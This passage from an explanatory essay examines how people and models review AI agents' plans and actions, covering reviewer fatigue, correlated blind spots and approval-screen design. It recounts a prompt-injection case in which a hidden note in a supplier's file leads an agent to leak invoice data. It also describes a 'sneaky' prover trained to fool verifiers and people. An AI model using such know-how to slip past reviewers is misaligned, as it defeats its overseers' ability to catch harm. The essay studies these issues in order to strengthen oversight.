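The reviewer in the model at first catches every dangerous action. After a certain number of reviews, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. A reviewer who tires after 25 reviews would catch one dangerous action in five from the 65th review onwards.

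Turan applied the model to 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The table compares sending the reviewer every action with sending only the share at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
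|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the program sends the reviewer fewer actions, some dangerous ones run without review. But skipping routine actions leaves the reviewer more attention for dangerous ones later. In this model, the gain in attention outweighs the loss in coverage until the program lets too much through.

Turan is clear that this result follows from the assumption about fatigue, not from measurements of real people. The reviewer in the model also never recovers, while a real one could take a break or hand over to a colleague. The percentages therefore shouldn't guide anyone's settings. The model does show that a company can't assume more approvals are safer and would need to measure how quickly its own reviewers tire.

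### How experienced users supervise agents

Some users seem to deal with the number of approval prompts by changing how they supervise. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

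The higher interruption rate fits a change from checking everything in advance to watching for trouble. It doesn't look like people have simply stopped paying attention. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt, while people who let the agent run have to step in when something goes wrong.

Anthropic's figures don't show that experienced users catch more errors. These users may give the agent harder work, which goes wrong more often, and the figures don't include mistakes that nobody noticed. Interrupting also comes too late for some actions. A user can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a file and restore the old version, but can't take back an email sent to 200 customers.

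Plan review should reduce approval fatigue, since a manager who reads one plan in the morning is less tired than one who has answered 300 prompts by evening. But participants in the study by He and colleagues judged only six plans and still trusted most of the faulty ones, so fatigue can't be the main reason for their trust. Fewer approvals would give the ticket managers more time for each plan, but they would still need to know who wrote last on the old tickets.

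## When do readable checkpoints leave fewer errors undetected?

A review that misses most faults can still be worth having if it catches some that nobody else would have caught. Supporters of checkpoints therefore need to show only that reading a plan before the agent acts raises the chance of finding a fault, not that managers read plans well.

### What a readable plan adds

A plan shows how the agent has understood its task while a misunderstanding is still easy to fix. The managers who wrote "without closing unresolved cases" can see from the plan that the agent doesn't count archiving as closing, and they can correct that with one sentence. If they learn it from angry customers instead, they may have to make 200 apologies.

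Asking for a plan also lets managers refuse anything they can't follow. Suppose the agent proposes a 400-line script that ranks tickets by a formula nobody can explain. The script may be excellent, or it may leave out every ticket written in Portuguese. If the managers reject all such proposals, any fault they miss will be in a plan written in plain language, where faults are easier to spot.

They will lose some good ideas this way. The AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes raised a similar worry in a comment on Jeremy Gillen's post *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, which suggested withholding part of the goal from the planner. Byrnes argued that clever unexpected solutions and loopholes are the same kind of thing, and that people call them one or the other depending on whether they like the result. Anything that blocks loopholes would then also block clever solutions. Gillen replied that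 the two differ because only a loophole exploits a gap between the stated goal and the real one.

If Gillen is right, readable plans help because managers who know what they want can look for that gap themselves. They could approve an odd plan, such as phoning the fifty customers who have waited longest and only then opening any tickets, because they can see what it would do for those customers.

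A long task can also have several checkpoints, so that the approver judges a smaller piece each time. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to confirming everything at the end. In the paper's own survey of 21 programmers, 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones. These preferences don't show that people catch more errors this way, and splitting up the work can also hide a fault in how the pieces fit together.

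An approved plan is also a record to check the results against. If the plan was to archive 1,400 tickets and the agent archived 2,100, the count shows that something went wrong, such as a script bug that changed 14 days to 4. The company can also review plans that turned out badly for faults its managers keep approving.

### Seeing a plan and understanding it

In the same comment thread, Byrnes wrote that if people get to "see and understand" an AI's plans before it carries them out, no problem is left to solve. He was setting this aside as an easy case before turning to harder ones. Whether it is easy depends on what counts as understanding a plan.

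If understanding a plan only means understanding each sentence in it, Byrnes's claim is false. The managers know exactly what "archive tickets inactive for 14 days" means and still approve it. The people who trusted the faulty currency plan in the experiment with everyday tasks could presumably understand every step too.

If understanding means knowing everything the plan will cause, the claim is nearly true by definition. But then managers can't tell whether they understand a plan, because a plan with a defect they have overlooked looks the same to them as one with no defect. Even with perfect understanding, the agent might not follow the plan, and the managers might be wrong about what they want.

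Asking approvers to predict the results that matter is a more useful test. Before approving the 14-day rule, each manager could write down how many customers will lose their place in the queue. If they write "about ten" and the records later show 200, they didn't understand the plan, even if they could recite it. This takes a few minutes and gives the company a number it can track, but it works only for results that somebody thinks to ask about.

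### Adding a second check

Few companies would rely on a single reader for important plans. Suppose 200 of a company's plans are faulty, and a manager catches 60% of the faults. That leaves 80. A colleague then reads the same plans and also catches 60% of faults in general. How many faults are left depends on how well the colleague does with those 80:

faults left = 200 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − k)

Here k is the colleague's catch rate *on the faults the manager missed*. If the two miss faults independently, k is 60% and 32 faults are left. If the colleague misses the same faults as the manager, k is zero and all 80 are left, although the company has paid for twice as much reading.

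Most pairs of reviewers will fall between these cases. If ρ is the correlation between the two people's misses, the number of faults left is 32 + 48ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves 56.

A negative correlation is better than independence and leaves fewer than 32 faults. It arises when each person tends to catch what the other misses, for example because one looks mainly for customers who would lose their place and the other for records the company must keep by law.

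Three things help to keep k high.

A second reviewer can catch more faults by checking information the first didn't have. Suppose 60 of the 200 faults can't be seen in the text of the plan because they depend on who wrote last on each ticket. To catch 60% of all the faults, the manager must catch 120 of the 140 visible ones. A colleague who is equally good at reading plans then catches about 17 of the remaining 20, which leaves about 63 faults. However many more people read the plan, at least 60 will remain. A colleague who opens the ticket records can catch some of those 60.

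Readable checkpoints leave fewer errors undetected when the people reading them have different blind spots. Two people with the same information can both trust a plan because it is tidy, but this is less likely if they differ in training, duties or habits.

*No training on the checker's decisions.* Wen and colleagues' evaluators caught 59% of the wrong answers in the reading task before the model was trained and 35% afterwards. If training on the manager's approvals had a similar effect, 130 of the 200 faults would get past the manager. A colleague with different blind spots would still catch 60% of those, leaving 52, if the company didn't train on the colleague's decisions. If it trained on both people's decisions and both catch rates fell to 35%, about 85 would be left. A colleague who shared all the manager's blind spots would catch none of the 130, even if the company hadn't trained on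 that colleague's decisions.

These figures are calculated as if every caught fault were repaired. The more faults that come back in a form both people miss, the smaller the benefit.

### What the approver is shown

Permission prompts provide some of the best evidence that information matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless but complete something the user has forbidden.

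In one example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows where the contents came from can see the problem.

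The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned each to one of four approval screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, six of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 s |
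| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 s |
| The same facts as the full log, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 s |

The catch rate rises from 45% in the top row to 76% in the bottom row. Most of the gain came from giving people more facts. The screen in the last row quoted the user's restriction at the top and stated, just above the buttons, where the file's contents came from and who would receive them. It added no new facts, and people still had to decide for themselves whether sharing the contents broke the restriction.

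This arrangement may have helped, but the study was too small to confirm it. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with it, compared with 39 of 120 with the ordinary log. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more). For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed for such cases.

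Better screens also made people refuse slightly more sound requests. That would matter more in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe. Suppose 100 requests in 10,000 are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. They would refuse 76 unsafe requests and about 1,400 sound ones with the best screen, compared with 45 and about 825 with the short description. People who rarely see an unsafe request would probably refuse less often and miss more of the unsafe ones.

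In a real product, a program would have to work out these consequences by tracking which data went into each file. Hossain and colleagues built such a program and tested it without human reviewers. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked whatever it flagged or couldn't trace, the share of attacks in which one agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The number of legitimate tasks the agent completed also fell, from 104 to 100 out of 120.

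A person who reads the program's statement is not an independent check on the program. If the program loses track of where a file came from, the statement leaves that out too, so the person has the least information when the program has failed. A company that wants an independent check could have someone open a sample of the files.

The same idea applies fairly directly to plans. After the 14-day rule has caused an unexpected problem once, the managers can require every plan to state how many waiting customers it affects.

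### Models as reviewers

Companies increasingly use a second model to check an agent's work because models are cheap and don't get tired. The evidence is best for code, where later bug reports show what a review missed.

For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and traced each to the code change that introduced it. They gave review agents the change and the rest of the project as it was at the time, without telling them there was a bug. Three other models then judged whether each review had identified the bug.

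The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but they found the bug in only 56.2%. So when they missed the bug, they had usually opened the right file but failed to recognize the problem. The human reviewers in the earlier study of silent defects also sometimes produced evidence of a defect and overlooked it.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best. Its five most important comments included the bug in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. Reviewers are improving so fast that today's catch rate is a poor guide to next year's. But performance dropped by up to 25.5% on two very large private projects at one company, where finding the bugs more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. Bugs visible in the change itself were much easier to find everywhere.

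The benchmark also provides a rare measure of how often a model misses the same bugs as people. Human reviewers had caught half of the 1,000 bugs before the change went into the project, and people found the other half only later. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

Of the 1,000 bugs, 179 escaped both the model and the reviewers. About 141 would have done so if their misses had been independent, and 281 if the reviewers had missed everything the model missed. Their misses therefore overlapped more than chance would predict, but by a fairly small amount, and the model would have been a useful second reader.

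This probably understates the overlap, because the benchmark can include only bugs that somebody eventually noticed. It leaves out any bug that people and models both keep missing.

Human reviewers did relatively better with bugs that make code hard to maintain, while agents did relatively better with severe bugs and reliability problems. Differences like this make a second check worth the effort.

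Adding more models helped less than one might expect. Yang and colleagues started with a single reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and tried several ways to improve it. In the versions with three reviews, another agent merged the reviews into one list.

| Reviewer | Bugs found in the top five comments | Average cost per change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| Three reviews by the same model | 60.8% | $6.31 |
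| Three reviews by different models | 59.8% | $6.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone, asked for a more comprehensive review | 62.7% | $1.59 |

Three different models did no better than the same model run three times. Models from different companies may miss much the same errors. The merging agent may instead have dropped some correct findings or ranked them too low, so the test doesn't directly measure how much the missed errors overlap. Either way, a company shouldn't assume that reviewers from three vendors provide three independent checks.

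The work under review can also mislead every reviewer in the same way. In one case, a change's description and a code comment both explained what a condition was supposed to do. The condition didn't do it, but every model approved it. The same could happen with plans if an agent wrongly writes "this affects only resolved tickets" and every reviewer believes it.

Running code can provide information the author didn't supply, though the agents did so in only about 8% of their turns. When Claude Opus 5 tested a change to a video downloader on archived web pages, it found that the new code worked on only two of nine livestream pages. For the backlog, the equivalent is to run the 14-day rule as a search, without archiving anything, and read ten of the tickets it finds.

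In a much smaller study, *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had agents from OpenAI and Anthropic review each other's finished answers to 20 questions about a codebase. In 8 of the 20 cases, the reviewer raised at least one point that would have substantially improved the answer if accepted. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that share runs from 19% to 64%. An Anthropic model made these judgements and no human audited them, although the researchers hid from it which model had written what.

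We can't tell from the study how many errors the reviewers missed. We also can't tell whether using another company's model mattered, because no agent reviewed answers from its own company's model.

Xu and Chen say more about how a review can fail unnoticed. Their software used to count a review as complete even when the reviewer had received only part of the answer. In a later test, the old version accepted a favourable review after delivering just 1% of the text. A different fault let a review count as complete after the reviewer's program had crashed. The software hadn't recorded which programs crashed, so the researchers couldn't tell which results to trust. They set aside 25 observations from a follow-up study and began collecting again.

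A company that uses model reviewers could test for such failures by occasionally submitting a plan with an obvious fault on its last page.

### Keeping the check separate from what it checks

In the same discussion of Gillen's post, Byrnes pointed to Richard Feynman's 1986 account of how NASA tested the space shuttle's software. The developers checked their own work at every stage. A separate group then took what Feynman called an "adversary attitude" and tested the finished software as if it were a customer. If the group found an error, NASA treated it as very serious and studied how it had arisen. By Feynman's account, the group had found such an error only about six times.

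NASA used the second group's verdicts to find problems in the way it wrote software, not to keep adjusting a program until the group stopped objecting. Six findings also give developers very little information about what the testers tend to miss. A coding agent that submits work to the same reviewer thousands of times can learn far more about what that reviewer misses.

Verdicts can change how an agent behaves even when nobody trains the model on them. Shukla and colleagues built a coding agent, also called Hedwig, in which a user's approvals and denials train a small separate program that decides when the agent has to ask for approval. The underlying language model stays unchanged. After a user approves changes to one file five times, for example, the agent will ask less often about that file in later sessions.

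This should reduce approval fatigue, but it could also reduce checking of plans with hidden defects. If a manager approves five archiving plans without noticing the neglected customers, a system like this will count the approvals as evidence that archiving is safe and show the manager fewer such plans. A denial would lead to more checking, but the manager has to notice the fault first. The system also counts failed tests against the agent, which helps when a test can reveal the fault.

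Hedwig also saves users' corrections and adds relevant ones to the agent's later instructions, so the corrections, like an agent's own notes, can shape later plans.

Shukla and colleagues tested the system on only 11 edits, with made-up approval histories. When the history belonged to a cautious user, the system asked about all four edits that a judging model marked as needing approval, plus two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences written in its instruction file, asked about two of the four. The test didn't include approvals given by mistake.

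A company could get most of the benefit with less risk by relaxing its checks only after confirming a good result. For example, after approving five archiving plans, it would give the agent more freedom only if somebody had looked at the tickets afterwards.

### Training models to be easy to check

Researchers have also used training to make a model's work easier to check. Whether training on a check's verdict helps in this way or is better avoided, as has seemed to be the case so far, depends on what else the reward is based on.

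In the best-known experiment, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, which made it harder to fool.

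During training, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so learning to fool a small model also taught the prover to fool people. When the researchers trained a model only to get correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check. Making solutions easy to check reduced accuracy somewhat.

The helpful prover earned no reward for convincing the verifier of a wrong answer. In the ticket example, suppose managers approve 95% of plans with hidden defects, 90% of good plans that are clearly written, and 50% of good plans that are hard to follow. Training on approval alone favours the defective plans. If a plan earns reward only when both the managers approve it and the records later show that customers got answers, the defective plans earn nothing, and training favours the good plans that are clearly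 written.

The rule against training on the verdict therefore doesn't apply when the training also uses a reliable measure of the result. School mathematics has such a measure in its answer key, and a company with a support backlog has something close to one, but no such measure exists for a ten-year strategy at the time of training.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, study problems where no person could check the whole argument. One model breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each is to be true. They want to rule out arguments made of many plausible steps that contain a mistake nobody can find. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the honest side can win without much more computing power than its opponent. This result about dividing work into parts that can be judged is theoretical, so a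 company would still need evidence that its own plans meet the assumptions.

### Studies approved before their results

In science, a form of plan review called a *registered report* almost completely stops journals from selecting studies by their results. Researchers send a journal their question and methods before they collect data. Reviewers can ask for changes, and the journal then commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

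*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% figure is hard to believe, though a lower one isn't automatically better. Suppose half of psychologists' hypotheses are true, and studies detect a true effect 80% of the time and wrongly support a false one 5% of the time. Then about 43% of studies should find support. To reach 96%, nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and nearly every study large enough to detect the effect. More likely, many disappointing results went unpublished, or researchers tried different analyses until one supported their hypothesis.

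Part of the difference may have other causes. For example, many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may choose this format for hypotheses they doubt.

Reviewers of a registered report judge the study before it has results, so they can't favour it for an exciting one. Researchers may still choose fashionable questions or familiar methods to please reviewers, but that pressure seems much less harmful than pressure to produce a positive finding. Someone approving agents' plans can get some of the same protection by judging what a plan does before looking at how many tickets it promises to clear.

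People don't always follow the plans they put on file. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, examined 27 psychology studies whose authors had publicly registered their plans in advance. These were not registered reports, so no journal had approved the plans beforehand. Only two studies had no deviations. One disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. The deviations were mostly in matters such as sample size, which data to exclude and how to analyse the rest.

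Some of those changes may have been sensible. But readers who saw a registered plan could easily have assumed that the researchers had followed it, just as several of the developers interviewed earlier assumed that their agents had followed their plans. The registered plans made it possible to find the deviations, but somebody still had to compare 27 plans with 27 papers. With agents, software can do part of that work by checking the log of actions against the approved plan.

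### Software with a proof

In *formal verification*, developers write down precisely what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program does it. This is an unusually strict form of approval, because the computer checks every line and its result isn't affected by fatigue or tidy writing.

Verification can remove whole classes of error. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) reports more than 325 new bugs in widely used compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The researchers found the bugs by testing the compilers on randomly generated programs. One compiler, CompCert, had a verified core, and the researchers found some errors in its unverified parts. Every other compiler translated some programs incorrectly, but the researchers found no such errors in CompCert's verified core, even after about six years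 of processor time.

Faults can remain in whatever a proof doesn't cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that let several computers work together even when some fail. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the file system, where the proofs relied on false assumptions. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers also looked for bugs in the verified protocols themselves and found none.

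The three bugs in the specifications are the kind of error a proof checker can't catch, just as a manager who checks a plan only against the written instruction can't discover that the instruction is wrong.

But verification didn't necessarily push the errors to the edges. Unverified systems also depend on networks and files, and they can have protocol bugs too. Because Fonseca and colleagues knew which assumptions the proofs relied on, they could build tests aimed at those assumptions. The tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

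The ticket managers could do the same with the assumptions behind a plan they have approved. If the plan relies on an archived ticket reopening when the customer replies, someone can archive a test ticket, send a reply and see whether it reopens.
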